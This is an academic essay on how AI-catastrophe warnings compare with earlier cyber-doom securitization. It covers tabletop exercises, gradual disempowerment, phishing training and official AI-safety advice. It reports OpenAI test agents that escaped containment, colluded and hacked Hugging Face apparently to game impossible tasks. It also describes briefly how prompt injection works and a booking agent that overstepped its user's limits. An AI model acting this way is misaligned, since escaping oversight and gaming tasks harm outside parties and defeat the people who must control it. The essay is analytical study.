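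In all four runs, the players wanted to shut down vulnerable systems but doubted that the government could. Players in 1995 had mostly rejected shutdowns. The AI scenario may have made players more willing to take drastic steps, but RAND's outline of it already has the government considering a shutdown of digital systems, which may have suggested the idea to them. Participants in two runs raised concerns about security and civil rights when they discussed installing shutdown switches in networked products. By RAND's count, only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and most of the others were analysts, so the exercise is weak evidence of what a real committee would accept.

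*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs of another exercise in the series, with 119 participants. The disaster in this one is slower: someone accidentally releases an AI-generated virus and causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The participants' judgments depended partly on whether they thought AI had transformed biological threats or only made existing ones worse. Their top priority was better disease surveillance and early warning, which would also help against a natural outbreak. People who lived through the coronavirus pandemic have some idea of what this disaster would be like, so the scenario has something close to a founding incident.

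RAND Europe used the same method for a much less dramatic crisis. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, which RAND Europe developed with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the government had funded and promoted, for large numbers of cyberattacks. In the second turn, an equally capable rival appeared that had few safeguards and that anyone could download, so the government lost its leverage over FlowGPT's developer.

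The published summary describes no mass death or machine takeover, so this isn't an AI catastrophe claim. The officials argued about whether they faced a national crisis or a worsening routine problem. Their debate resembles Dunn Cavelty's picture of cyber security as a continuum between emergency and technical routine. It also suggests that the cascade in the Los Angeles exercise came from the choice of scenario, not the "Day After" method.

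The officials wanted governments to agree in advance on thresholds for declaring a crisis. A certain number of attacks or level of damage could then trigger the declaration without anybody having to persuade an audience. That might protect the public from an alarmist minister, but any public debate would take place when hardly anyone was paying attention.

### Gradual disempowerment

Other writers describe catastrophes with no sudden takeover. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes an accumulative scenario in which manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and rights violations slowly weaken society, then together trigger an irreversible collapse. Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe "gradual disempowerment", in which AI takes over more and more economic, cultural and government work because it performs better than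 people, until institutions no longer serve human interests. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarizes and criticizes both accounts.

Kasirzadeh's scenario closely matches Hansen and Nissenbaum's description of environmental warnings, in which harm builds slowly to a threshold. Kulveit and colleagues' version doesn't need a final collapse, so there may never be a particular day on which the disaster happens. In both scenarios, as in hypersecuritization, the harms reinforce each other and people can't reverse them. But neither scenario has the speed of hypersecuritization, so it is hard to argue that there is no time for ordinary politics. Pollution and climate change show that people can also fail to act in the time they have.

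Jedlička objects that these gradual scenarios underestimate how people would react. The scenarios include feedback that worsens the dangers but none that slows them down, so society drifts toward catastrophe with hardly any opposition. He argues that people have always interpreted new technologies, organized around them and fought over them, and that the same conflicts could redirect AI. One reply is that a firm that refuses to automate will lose to competitors that automate. That pressure explains why a single firm would give in, but not why legislatures would. Governments have restricted profitable technologies before, including asbestos and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

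His objection is much weaker against a sudden takeover, because people would have no time to organize. Speed makes a scenario more frightening and also removes the need to explain why nobody stops the disaster. In its slower stretches, *AI 2027* explains the lack of resistance by having Agent-5 win over or discredit potential opponents, which requires an extraordinarily persuasive AI. Anyone who relies on speed or persuasion in this way needs separate evidence for it.

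Jedlička also thinks the expectation of powerful AI could cause serious disruption before any such AI exists. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers wrongly believe a bank is failing, withdraw their money, and so make it fail. If he is right, a warning can affect the danger it describes. A government that believes a rival is about to build a decisive AI may act recklessly, even if the rival is not close to building one.

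Analysts and regulators have begun to describe these differences of speed in technical terms. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks and maps possible steps from hazard to harm. He notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes high velocity, cascading effects and irreversibility among the characteristics that help determine which risks count as systemic. Hansen and Nissenbaum found these features in political warnings about cyber disaster. Because these features now also appear in a compliance document for AI companies, their presence in a text does not prove that the writer wants emergency powers.

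### Is the Hugging Face break-in a founding incident?

Smith and colleagues expect American policy on AGI to develop mainly through crises and specific incidents. Until 2026, people who warned about AI catastrophe had to rely on analogies, above all with nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews studies that use nuclear weapons mainly as an example of a technology that forced states to rethink their strategy. In one model it covers, which combines an arms race with a patent race, investment in safety can increase danger by encouraging developers to release less mature systems sooner. Such studies may help governments think about competition, but the bombing of Hiroshima doesn't illustrate what losing control of an AI would be like.

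In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. Some of the agents got out of the isolated test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced an "unprecedented cyber incident" on 21 July.

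METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to pass anyway. They seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. METR inferred this largely from the agents' messages and written reasoning. Because there was so much material, it had to delegate much of the analysis to AI tools it described as often unreliable, so the finding about motive is well informed but not certain.

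One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the incident "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last one. A warning shot normally comes from someone who wants to send a message and could aim the next shot at a person, but these agents were not trying to warn anybody. Calling the break-in a warning shot also assumes that it is an early stage of something much worse, which is the point in dispute.

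The break-in is a small precedent for catastrophe. Nobody has reported any deaths from it, and the attack wound down as many of the agents' runs ended. Early cyber incidents were small too. Vladimir Levin's theft from Citibank customers was serious for the bank but gave little evidence of whether hackers could destroy a country. To predict a national disaster from it, someone had to imagine many more attackers with greater skill and a different motive. Predicting the end of human control from the Hugging Face break-in also requires assuming several large changes, including AI that is much more capable, pursues goals over years and resists being shut down.

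However, the Hugging Face agents did several things that AI catastrophe claims depend on. Hundreds of them coordinated without permission, left the environment meant to contain them and attacked an outside company. Some joined the attack even though they recognized it was outside their assigned task. Their apparent motive also resembles the one in *AI 2027*, where the AI mainly wants to do impressive research and gain resources and doesn't particularly hate people. Levin's case showed only that a thief would steal from a bank if he could, which nobody had doubted, but the Hugging Face incident showed that AI agents can behave this way on a large scale without anyone telling them to.

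The break-in at Hugging Face is therefore a precedent for how a catastrophe might begin, but not for how much harm it would do. People could estimate the damage of a nuclear war by multiplying the damage at Hiroshima, but they can't estimate the harm from an AI catastrophe, such as human extinction, by multiplying the damage at Hugging Face, because that harm depends on what future AI will be able to do.

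The political response has been fairly ordinary so far. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in a state court. According to Boone, Bonta alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He calls OpenAI a "public nuisance" because its conduct could put critical infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk. He wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from the practices he considers risky. Bonta links referent objects by connecting a break-in at one company to the safety of the whole public. But he is asking a court to apply existing law, which is normal politics. The lawsuit is also the kind of resistance that Jedlička misses in the gradual scenarios.

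Both sides in the lawsuit describe the break-in as one of many problems. *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Bonta called it one of "80 known incidents". OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singled it out for a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta also considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of poor security practices. A founding incident usually shocks people because nobody thought it could happen. If Bonta is right, the break-in was more like an industrial accident at a company that had neglected its safety rules.

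### Stated mechanisms and measured behavior

People who warn about AI can reply that the comparison with cyber-doom is unfair, because many of their warnings explain how the catastrophe would happen and rest on measurements of what AI does. This is a reasonable reply to part of the criticism, since a scenario that predicts dated intermediate steps reduces what Hansen and Nissenbaum call "crucial ambiguity". Critics can check those steps well before the catastrophe is due. Cyber-doom scenarios rarely included such steps, and warnings of an "electronic Pearl Harbor" gave no date by which they could be proved wrong.

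Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) tested their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found in February that progress on the quantities they had forecast was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. A preliminary look at data up to July raised the figure to about 75 percent. They have also changed their forecasts as evidence came in. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a company would keep even if it meant laying off all its human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 between January and April 2026. In November the group calculated that AI was speeding up research about as much as *AI 2027* had predicted for five months later. These results measure different things, and AI can fall behind the scenario on some benchmarks while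 helping researchers more than the scenario predicted.

The authors graded their own predictions, and only those for 2025, the least dramatic part of the story. There is good evidence that AI speeds up research and sometimes breaks rules to complete a task. The evidence that an AI could manipulate a whole government is much weaker, and no one can directly observe an AI deciding to kill everyone. Someone who accepts the first third of *AI 2027* because events have roughly matched it still needs separate reasons to accept the rest.

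Skeptical reviews also need checking against later events. Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers and found that claims about AI and existential risk were bold but often unsubstantiated. They searched for papers on 27 September 2024, before *AI 2027* and almost two years before the Hugging Face break-in. They also left out blogs, books and other work without peer review, though they cite an earlier finding that such work dominates the debate. Their conclusion therefore covers only part of the literature up to September 2024. Their criticism of papers that tied the loss of human control to machine consciousness or self-awareness is still fair, but explaining why the agents at Hugging Face cheated doesn't require settling whether they were conscious.

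They also found that few papers considered politics, infrastructure or the power of large technology companies. This criticism has held up better, since Jedlička made a similar one of the gradual scenarios in 2026. Chin's complaint that most warnings are vague about how today's AI could become catastrophic fits the 2023 statement well but not *AI 2027*, which appeared five months before his paper.

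A warning can give a precise date and still be hard to test. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, thinks AI could take over within six to 12 months and has called for a pause. If people are still in control at the end of 2027, that will not prove Christiano wrong, because he said only that a takeover was possible. We would need many such forecasts to judge how well he estimates these risks, and after a takeover nobody could check the remaining ones.

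## What are everyday security practices?

Everyday security practices are the ways governments and companies appeal to people's ordinary experiences, such as having a bank card misused or an email account broken into, to win their cooperation in protecting the network. Few people have lived through a national disaster caused by computers, so governments and companies also use these experiences to make disaster scenarios more believable.

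Hansen and Nissenbaum use "everyday security practices" to mean the practices of ordinary citizens who use a computer at home or at work. The term has an older meaning that is easy to confuse with theirs. Didier Bigo and Jef Huysmans, who study how security politics affects migrants, use it for the daily routines of security professionals, such as a border guard deciding which travelers to question. Most of Hansen and Nissenbaum's evidence is what officials told citizens. They say little about what citizens then did, which later researchers have studied.

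### How familiar trouble supports a disaster scenario

Warnings about computers describe dangers people face in everyday life, such as card fraud, identity theft and email scams, while Cold War warnings about nuclear war described the end of everyday life. Environmental warnings are closer to those about computers, but Hansen and Nissenbaum think they lack the same sense of immediate personal danger. A traveler can collect frequent flyer miles without feeling personally threatened by the thinning ozone layer, whereas someone who downloads the wrong program may give a stranger access to her bank account that afternoon.

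They suggest that RAND's 1996 scenario, in which Russians loot Western banks, may seem much more credible to a person whose credit card has been abused online. This is plausible, but they offer no evidence for it. A customer whose bank refunded her within a week might conclude that the financial system copes fairly well. Gomez and Villar didn't ask participants about their own bad experiences, so their experiments don't settle the question.

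Another example shows that people can't escape the danger by avoiding computers. On 4 and 5 June 2007, 20,000 Danes did not receive their medication because a server broke down at the Danish Medicines Agency, which routes all prescriptions from doctors to pharmacies. The failure illustrates dependence on computers better than it illustrates personal responsibility, since no patient could have prevented it. Hansen and Nissenbaum don't cite anyone who used the episode to argue for tighter security, though a speaker could.

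### Partner, liability and threat

Officials who ask citizens to help with cyber security also tend to tell them that they are part of the problem. Hansen and Nissenbaum describe the individual as simultaneously a responsible partner, a liability and even a threat. The same person can be a partner when she installs an update, a liability when she forgets the next one, and a threat when an attacker takes over her computer.

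A home user's carelessness can affect national security because attackers can hijack her computer. They can install software that lets them send emails from it, or use it with thousands of others to flood a website with traffic until it stops working. She may not notice. One infected computer is a problem for its owner, but a large number of them can shut down the website of a bank or a ministry.

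The White House wrote in its 2003 cyber security strategy that each American who depends on cyberspace "must secure the part that they own or for which they are responsible". The strategy also promised to keep federal authorities out of homes and small businesses, which left the work to the people inside. FBI officials later went further and suggested driver licenses for computer owners, a proposal that treats citizens less as partners than as dangers to others until they pass a test.

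OnGuard Online, a website set up by the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, took a gentler approach. It warned people who swapped files directly with other users that they might break copyright law, download a virus or mislabeled pornography, or help cause a security breach. This makes the reader both a possible victim and a possible offender. The site's partners included the Department of Homeland Security and the National Consumers League. Hansen and Nissenbaum reasonably worry that such broad support makes resistance difficult, although reading the site was voluntary.

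Medical metaphors support this way of addressing people. Talk of "viruses" and "infected" computers suggests an epidemic, in which one person's irresponsible behavior endangers everybody's health. The comparison is partly accurate, because malicious programs spread from machine to machine. But unlike influenza, a computer virus has an author, and it often gets in through a flaw in software that a company sold. People who think of an epidemic may look for careless users and overlook the virus's author and the software company.

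Governments and businesses want to cause only so much fear, because both would suffer if people became too frightened to bank or shop online.

It is also doubtful that all these practices count as securitization. Road safety campaigns treat drivers as partners and as dangers to others, yet hardly anyone describes traffic as a threat to the nation's survival. Giving advice about file sharing involves neither breaking rules nor seeking emergency powers. Hansen and Nissenbaum answer that speakers present these everyday troubles as threats to the network and therefore to society. This fits the 2003 strategy well, but the quoted advice from OnGuard Online is mostly about trouble for the user.

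### Why firms share the responsibility

The American government has held companies jointly responsible for cyber security because they own much of the network and understand it better than officials do. The 2003 strategy described the private sector as generally best equipped to respond to a changing threat. Hansen and Nissenbaum add that the arrangement spreads the cost and the political burden, and helps the government answer critics worried about their privacy.

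Such partnerships can also give companies power over public decisions. *Global Cybersecurity* (Stevens, 2018) introduces political scientist Daniel McCarthy's argument that these partnerships entrench private political power, which undercuts the claim that cyber security is a public good.

Sharing responsibility can also mean that nobody takes it. In *Securitization and the Global Politics of Cybersecurity*, Lacy and Prince borrow the phrase "organized irresponsibility" from the sociologist Ulrich Beck, who used it to describe how governments, industry and researchers negotiate among themselves what counts as safe. One of their cases is the 2016 theft from Bangladesh's central bank, in which criminals tried to transfer $951 million. The bank had no firewall and connected to the international payment network through second-hand $10 switches. Even if ordinary customers had followed all the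 official advice, it would have made no difference.

### Advice first, then blame

In *Is the responsibilization of the cyber security risk reasonable and judicious?*, Renaud, Flowerday and colleagues (2018) argue that governments leave too much of cyber security to individuals. "Responsibilization" means that the state advises people how to avoid a risk, then leaves them to bear the consequences, and often the blame, if they fail. Renaud and colleagues think this describes cyber security in Britain, the United States and many other countries.

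Their example of blame is WannaCry, a program that locked computers and demanded payment in May 2017. Some early news reports blamed a user for falling for a phishing message, an email that tricks the reader into clicking a link or giving away a password. When that proved wrong, journalists blamed Microsoft, then Britain's National Health Service, then the British government for underfunding it, then the intelligence agencies, and eventually North Korea. Lacy and Prince note that the health service cancelled 6,900 appointments and that parts of it had not followed security recommendations.

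Renaud and colleagues judge whether advice is enough by asking whether managing a risk takes special expertise and whether one person's failure harms others. Someone who ignores advice about locking her house mostly hurts herself, but fires and infectious diseases require specialists and spread to other people. Governments once expected householders to prevent fires, found that this did not work, and now impose building codes and pay for fire brigades. Managing cyber risk takes expertise too, and one person's failure can harm others, so the researchers want governments to do more than give advice. Renaud et al. (2021) also argue from the economics of the division of labor that people who must be their own financial managers, educational advisers and security experts become less productive and may do none of these jobs well.

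Renaud and colleagues use contagion to argue that users deserve help, whereas Hansen and Nissenbaum saw the medical metaphor as a way of blaming irresponsible users. But help with contagion has often involved compulsion. When American authorities began to vaccinate people against smallpox, those who refused faced a $5 fine or 15 days in jail. A government that treated infected computers the same way might scan private machines or cut them off from the internet, powers that securitization scholars worry about. The argument for more help is still sound, but its supporters need to say how much compulsion they would accept.

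They also suggest that leaving individuals in charge has contributed to the success of cybercrime. They have less support for this claim. They mainly observe that the two grew together, but the number of people and devices online also grew at the same time.

Zimmermann and Renaud (2019) found in *Moving from a human as problem to a human as solution* that government, industry and hackers generally regard individuals as a problem, whatever their role. In *What Can a Critical Cybersecurity Do?* (Dwyer, Stevens and colleagues, 2022), Lizzie Coles-Kemp, who studies how people use security technology, criticizes the mantra that humans are "the weakest link" and the industry built around correcting them.

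### Citizens who feel like suspects

All this assumes that citizens and the state want to protect the same things. Coles-Kemp, Ashenden and O'Hara (2018), in *Why Should I?*, questioned that assumption in a community in North East England with long-term unemployment, as welfare services were moving online. They held five focus groups of four to eight people, who helped design a system for sharing information about benefits, debt, housing and jobs.

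The participants were afraid of the welfare system itself. They complained that claimants had to repay any overpayment but never recovered an underpayment, and one had taken nearly 18 months to phone the council about a change in circumstances. When they discussed the security of their own system, they asked whether the information would be reliable, and whether people who warned others about loan sharks or abusive staff would be safe. Government designers, by contrast, usually start by considering attackers who might misuse the system.

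Coles-Kemp and colleagues trace the bargain of obedience for protection to the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes. Citizens have little reason to cooperate if they feel that the state sees them as the threat, and if they cannot understand the state's systems while the state demands to understand them. They may work around the controls or look for protection elsewhere. The researchers also argue that a digital control is a poor substitute for an official who can explain and negotiate, even if both enforce the same rule.

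The study was small, and the researchers say they cannot generalize from it. Several of the complaints are about welfare policy and would apply to paper forms too. But the study does identify a problem with addressing people as both partners and threats, because the suspicion can undermine their cooperation.

### How much can trained users do?

Even willing partners may not be able to do what officials and employers ask of them. The best evidence comes from a trial at UC San Diego Health, a large medical center that tells its staff to "Be a Human Firewall". *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyzes eight rounds of simulated phishing emails that the center sent to 19,789 employees between January and October 2023. The center had randomly divided the employees into five groups. Those who clicked on the link saw only an error page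 if they were in the control group, and one of four kinds of training if they were in the other groups. The kinds of training differed in whether they were interactive and whether they discussed the email that had fooled the employee.

Training reduced the average failure rate across ten different emails by only 1.7 percentage points relative to the control group. The choice of email mattered far more. About 2 percent of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but 31 percent, or roughly 5,500 people, clicked on one about vacation policy, and training made almost no difference to how many clicked on the vacation message. Over the eight rounds, 56 percent of all employees clicked at least once. Employees who had recently taken the center's mandatory annual course on general security did no better than those who had taken it long ago.

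More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees formally completed fewer than a quarter. Those who completed an interactive session were 19 percent less likely to click on a later email. This may be because the training works when people pay attention, or because people who finish it are more careful anyway.

Results elsewhere are mixed. Lain and colleagues (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, showed a voluntary training page to half of the participants who fell for a simulated attack. That half later clicked more often than the other half (3,593 times against 3,087), possibly because the page made them feel protected. By contrast, *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports that continuous training reduced successful phishing from 8.5 percent in January to an average of 4.2 percent in the last quarter. But a fall over time may only mean that the later emails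 were less tempting. For this reason, Ho and colleagues argue that any test of training needs an untrained comparison group.

Most of the staff at a medical center clicked at least once within eight rounds, so it is hard to describe a person who clicks as unusually irresponsible. These trials measure employees rather than people at home, and a click alone is not a disaster, but a real attacker may need only one employee to click. It is reasonable for an employer to ask its staff to be careful, but not to rely on them as its main defense.

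Users may be more useful for raising the alarm than for avoiding every click. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) examined 17 simulated phishing campaigns sent to 19,341 university employees between 2016 and 2020. About 12 percent of the emails led to a click and fewer than 6 percent to a report. But an average campaign reached about 11,300 people, so it would have produced more than 600 reports. A security team can start to respond after a single report, whereas preventing every click requires everyone to be careful all the time. Hydari and colleagues also found that when training pages explicitly encouraged reporting, they could largely remove the tendency of people who had clicked once to click again. The pages were not assigned at random, so this evidence is weaker than a randomized trial would provide.

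## Are ordinary users and firms enlisted against AI dangers in the same way?

Governments and companies give people plenty of advice about using AI safely, much of it similar to the cyber security advice of the 2000s. Nearly all of it aims to protect users' own money and data, or other individuals they might harm. Everyday security practices, as Hansen and Nissenbaum describe them, tie a person's conduct to a danger to society as a whole. The concept therefore applies to AI catastrophe only when someone asks users to act, or points to their experience, in connection with mass death or a permanent loss of human control.

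### Staff training, scams and agents

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act requires organizations that supply or use AI systems to attend to their staff's "AI literacy". The original version, *Article 4 AI literacy* (2024), required them to ensure a sufficient level of it, as far as they could. Legislators said the aims were to get the most benefit from AI, protect fundamental rights, health and safety, and enable democratic control.

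The AI literacy duty became weaker on 27 July 2026, as Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026) explains. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), organizations must take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Legislators reasoned that strict obligations did not suit every kind of organization and especially burdened smaller firms.

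In 2026 the EU relaxed its rule on staff training to save small firms some paperwork, so it probably does not see untrained office staff as a route to catastrophe. EU law deals with the gravest risks through other rules, mainly duties on the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. The "urgent need" that legislators cited in the same regulation was to ban apps that make fake nude images of real people.

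The training could cover catastrophe, though nothing requires it to. The National Law Review reports that the European Commission's guidance of May 2025 listed what staff should understand, including how AI works, which systems their organization uses, and AI's "opportunities and dangers". The Commission added that asking staff to read a system's instructions might not be enough. It is unclear whether more ambitious training works, since Interface, a European think tank, found no published evidence that any AI literacy program does what Article 4 requires.

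Official advice on cloned voices is closer to the cyber security model, because it connects private citizens with the state. The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) describes text messages and AI-generated voice messages that seem to come from cabinet members, members of Congress or the White House. The targets include officials' relatives and acquaintances. Some impersonators ask for a code that gives them the victim's contact list, or for an introduction to someone the victim knows. A careless acquaintance can therefore lead an attacker to an official, much as a careless home user's computer could be used to attack a bank. Still, the FBI presents its advice as protection against fraud and the loss of sensitive information, which are serious harms but far less serious than mass death.

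The FBI suggests agreeing on a secret word with family members. It also recommends listening closely to a caller's tone, though it admits that a cloned voice can sound nearly identical to the real one. The secret word is better advice, since it doesn't depend on hearing any difference.

KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) says the FBI received 22,364 complaints about AI-related scams in 2025, with losses of $893 million, or about $40,000 per complaint. In July 2026 the FBI warned that criminals were using AI-generated videos and posing as its complaints staff to cheat people who had already lost money. Losses on this scale justify the advice without any mention of catastrophe.

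Newer advice concerns AI agents that read a person's email, browse the web and buy things for her. The main danger is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a message or web page that the agent reads. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* advises customers who let the company's AI model, Claude, work in their files and apps. It explains that an attack can work only if the agent can both read material from sources the customer does not control and take actions that harm her. Customers can reduce the risk by removing either condition, for example by keeping the agent away from unfamiliar websites or approving each purchase themselves.

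Anthropic treats its customers as both partners and liabilities. It asks them to watch for odd behavior and report it, which helps the company improve its defenses. It also tells them that they "remain responsible for all actions taken by Claude" on their behalf. Yet it tells them not to expect to check every command, and scheduled tasks can run while their computers are off, so customers are responsible for actions they cannot fully supervise. The harms Anthropic describes here are lost files, leaked data, unwanted purchases and the like.

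OpenAI's advice is similar. Its *Understanding prompt injections* recommends giving an agent specific tasks, because a broad instruction, such as dealing with all of one's email, makes it easier for an attacker to mislead the agent. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional setting that switches off live web access and several other features. The company also labels some features "Elevated Risk" and lets users decide whether to use them, writing that some may be comfortable with the risks. This is the language of consumer choice. If OpenAI believed that one person's careless setting could contribute to a catastrophe, it would have little reason to let her decide based on her own tolerance for risk.

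The software developer Simon Willison objects that companies burden users unfairly by leaving security decisions to them. Renaud and colleagues made much the same complaint about cyber security. Both want companies or the state to do more, and their argument does not depend on whether AI threatens humanity.

The companies do discuss catastrophe, but mostly in connection with their own work. In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) analyzed 75 public documents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, collected by July 2025. They found warnings about biological weapons and about AI that deliberately gets around its safeguards. The usual remedies were testing, monitoring and internal committees, which are jobs for company staff. Google wrote that companies and developers were "at the frontline of defense from bad actors". The researchers also found that the companies passed part of the burden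 to users through usage policies and reporting tools, while leaving unclear who would be responsible for actual harm. Their analysis is interpretive and covers only documents from the first 25 search results for each company, but the division of labor they describe matches the advice to customers.

### Firms that use AI

Employers' rules mostly protect the employer. In May 2023 Samsung banned its staff from using ChatGPT and similar tools on company devices after finding that some had uploaded sensitive code. Other employers allow such tools with conditions. At Dartmouth, an American university, *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices* gives users much the same advice as Anthropic does, including that they are responsible for whatever Claude does for them. OpenClaw is a popular AI agent that people install themselves. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks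 of OpenClaw* recommends that organizations tell staff what the agent may do and when a human has to approve its actions.

Governments use graver terms with firms than with individuals. On 1 May 2026 the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint guidance on AI agents, as NCSC-NZ's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026) records. In it, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners call for controls that protect "national security and critical infrastructure". But the harms they name are lost productivity, disrupted services, privacy breaches and cyber incidents. According to Cybersecurity Dive, they advise organizations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to prioritize being able to reverse an action over efficiency gains.

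Britain's National Cyber Security Centre issued further advice on 20 August. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that this followed several incidents in which AI models had done things nobody authorized. DIGIT reports that the center wants a named human role to be responsible for deploying an agent, for its access and for the consequences. It also says an organization should not deploy an agent it cannot understand, monitor or contain. OpenAI, which knows far more about its own agents than the average firm does, could not contain them in July.

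In earlier advice, which New Business reprinted, the center told firms to prepare for "loss of control". In a firm's incident plan, the phrase presumably means that an agent is doing damage on the firm's systems and staff cannot promptly stop it, whereas in claims about AI catastrophe it means that humanity has permanently lost control. The center did not connect the two meanings, but a manager who has planned for such an incident may find the catastrophe easier to imagine.

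### Users as possible threats

Some measures treat the user as a possible attacker, and the stated reason for these is sometimes to prevent catastrophe. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, including filters called Constitutional Classifiers, to stop people from using the model to develop or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. De and colleagues also describe Clio, a system Anthropic uses to study patterns across many conversations and find coordinated misuse that would not be visible in any single one.

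Other checks have more ordinary aims. In April 2025 OpenAI began asking some organizations for a government-issued ID before giving them access to its most advanced models, saying this would reduce unsafe use in general. In August 2025 it said it might refer a case to the police if its reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, which is meant to protect particular people from violence. The European Union mentions abuse detection and ways of reporting misuse as safeguards against sexual images of children and of adults who have not consented.

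The filters against weapons come closest to Hansen and Nissenbaum's idea of the user as a threat, but they don't depend on anyone's cooperation. A home user in 2003 had to install the update herself, so officials had to persuade her. A company can filter every conversation on its servers whether or not its customers share its fears, and most of them will never notice. A biologist will notice if the filter blocks her legitimate question, but Anthropic doesn't need to persuade her either.

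### Do everyday harms make catastrophe more believable?

In the most promising example, ABC News in Australia reported on 10 August 2026 that an AI assistant had booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the rules allowed, and had removed another customer from a waiting list. The assistant could not undo this. The next day, in advice written partly for individuals and families, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cited the case as an example of "goal misalignment", in which an AI pursues an objective in ways its user did not intend.

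Misalignment is also the mechanism in many AI catastrophe claims. Like the gym assistant, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to complete their tasks, and the AI in *AI 2027* kills people because they are in its way. A person who loses her place in a class to someone else's software has seen a trivial instance of this problem. Victims of card fraud, by contrast, learn little about how hackers might destroy a banking system. The gym example might make disaster scenarios more believable, although the assistant did not deceive anybody or resist correction, and the Australian agency did not mention catastrophe.

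Researchers have mostly tested a different idea, that talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, all American except for 1,500 Britons in the second experiment. Three groups each read five headlines with opening lines on one of three topics: AI as a catastrophic risk, its immediate harms such as bias, or its benefits. A fourth group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences between the groups would come from the subject rather than the writing.

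Headlines about catastrophe modestly raised participants' ratings of how capable AI is of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Participants in every group of the third experiment considered immediate harms more likely than catastrophe.

The evidence on whether warnings of catastrophe distract people from immediate harms is mostly reassuring. In the second experiment, catastrophe headlines lowered ratings of the significance of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance once the researchers corrected for the number of tests. In the third and largest experiment, with 4,800 people, the estimated effect was slightly positive and far from significant. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes concluded that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically"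 come at the expense of present ones. The commentary *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further, recommending the assumption that claims of distraction are generally false. The experiments better support Hoes's more cautious wording, since they measured reactions to a few headlines, not, for example, how legislators divide their time.

Hansen and Nissenbaum suggest an effect in the other direction, that everyday trouble makes people more likely to believe in disaster. Hoes and Gilardi could have tested part of this, because one of their groups read about immediate harms. Their article charts how this group and the control group rated catastrophe in the third experiment, but it estimates only the effects of the catastrophe headlines. They have published their data, so someone could estimate how reading about immediate harms affected those ratings.

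Two of their other results are indirectly relevant. A statistical analysis showed that participants' answers about catastrophe and about immediate harms formed separate clusters, so people did not seem to see a biased hiring program as a milder form of the same danger as extinction. Even so, the catastrophe headlines in the first experiment also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms, by 0.18 points. The increase was smaller in the third experiment and not significant after correction.

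Even a clear result would not show the effect of personal experience, because reading about a cloned voice is very different from sending money to a scammer who used one. A better study would follow a large group of people over time and compare those who fell victim to AI fraud with similar people who did not. It would also need to be recent, because participants in 2024 had not heard of AI agents breaking into a company.

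Press coverage may not draw much on such experience anyway. In *AI and cybersecurity*, Vulpe, Rughiniș and colleagues analyzed articles on the subject in the technology magazine WIRED. One theme they found was the "individualization of risk", yet the coverage often marginalized ordinary people's opinions. WIRED's readers are hardly typical of the public, though, and television news may well give fraud victims more room.

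### Where a user's conduct could matter

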